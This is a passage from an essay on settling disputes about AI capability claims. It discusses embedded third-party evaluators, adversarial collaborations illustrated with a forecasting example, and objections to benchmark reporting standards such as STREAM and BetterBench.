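Another solution is to let a trusted outsider see what the public can't. STREAM's independent statements work this way, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further by pledging to embed third-party evaluators in their companies. An embedded evaluator could find out how many times a company had run a test before publishing a score, which outsiders couldn't learn about o3 or Astra. But the evaluator's findings would settle the matter for the public only if the evaluator could see complete records and report unwelcome results without the company's permission.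 Readers would still have to decide whether the best run or a typical one should count.

### Agreeing on the test beforehand

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and say in advance what each result would mean. This should help when each side can explain away the other's evidence, as in the dispute over Apple's puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi experiment would have been harder to dismiss if Shojaee and Lawsen had both beforehand accepted it as fair and predicted the result.

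The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2024 project with 22 forecasters and experts. One group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other at 0.12%. They worked together to find questions about events by 2030 that might change their minds, but neither group moved much towards the other. The institute expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

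The way forecasters update their probabilities helps explain why the figure is so low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* data files use an imaginary forecaster, Eve, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030, but finding out whether it happened would not change her 3% estimate.

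Suppose a second forecaster starts at 20%, agrees that the attack has a 15% chance, and would go up to 30% if it happens. To be consistent, she must drop to about 18.2% if it doesn't, because 0.15 × 30 + 0.85 × 18.2 is about 20.

| | Eve | Second forecaster | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 3% | 20% | 17 |
| The attack happens | 3% | 30% | 27 |
| No attack | 3% | 18.2% | 15.2 |

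The likely result narrows the gap by less than two points, while the unlikely one widens it by ten. Weighted by probability, these changes cancel out, so the expected gap is still 17 points. Forecasters like these can expect to move closer together only if they disagree about how likely the attack is, because then the result surprises one of them more than the other.

People who want to settle a dispute about capability should therefore look for a test on which the two sides predict different results. This is often easier than it was for the forecasters, who disagreed about the rest of the century. Two researchers who disagree about why a model fails at the Tower of Hanoi can devise and run a test within a day.

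Joint studies of AI capability claims still seem to be rare, and most experience with the method comes from fields such as psychology and ecology. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), a survey of scholars who had completed an adversarial collaboration, found that the usual outcome was a better understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. The survey didn't include anyone whose collaboration had broken down, so it probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

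Some disagreements can't be reduced to an experiment. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) offers a template for arguments about theories. In one possible outcome, the critic concedes only that their objections haven't forced fundamental changes to the theory in the time allowed. People who disagree about theory of mind could perhaps reach a similarly limited agreement. They would still define it differently, but each side might accept that the other's definition was coherent and that the other's results followed from that definition.

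### Objections to standards

Companies test new models on tight release schedules, and some of the missing evidence is expensive to collect. They would have to recruit and pay human comparison groups, and halving a score's margin of error takes about four times as many questions. But a company already knows which model version it tested, how many questions there were and how often it ran them, so it can report these with almost no extra work. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template. Bean and colleagues accept that some benchmarks won't meet every item on their checklist, and ask only that the makers explain what they skipped. It seems reasonable to save the expensive evidence for claims on which a lot depends.

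Once criteria are public, people can also game them. Reuel and colleagues admit that a benchmark's makers could raise its BetterBench score by concentrating on the easy criteria, because all criteria carry equal weight, but they reply that the benchmark would still be better than one that met none. That's true, but a badly conceived test with excellent documentation may win more trust than it deserves. BetterBench doesn't judge whether a benchmark measures the ability in its title, since that would take experts in each field, and STREAM deliberately rates only the reporting. A company could therefore get full marks from STREAM for clearly describing a bad test, though readers would have the information they needed to notice the test was bad.

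A standard may also be designed around one party's purpose. A developer who compares two versions of a model daily wants a quick, simple score and may not care what theory of capability lies behind it. Jo and Wilson accept that such benchmarks are legitimate, but reply that the developer is still making assumptions about which differences are noise, and that writing them down needn't slow anyone's work. Their reply is persuasive for scores that a company later publishes, because strangers will use them for other purposes. For a score that never leaves the team, an Evaluation Card seems to add paperwork with little benefit.

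Other people care only whether a benchmark predicts what will happen when customers use the model. Jo and Wilson agree that this is the final test of success, but think an explicit theory can help explain why a prediction failed. A hospital with good evidence from its own pilot might reasonably say it doesn't need the explanation.

A standard could avoid taking sides by requiring evaluators to name the decision a score is meant to support and to provide only the evidence needed for that decision. Someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough, and a company and its critics may well disagree about that when the decision concerns biological safeguards.
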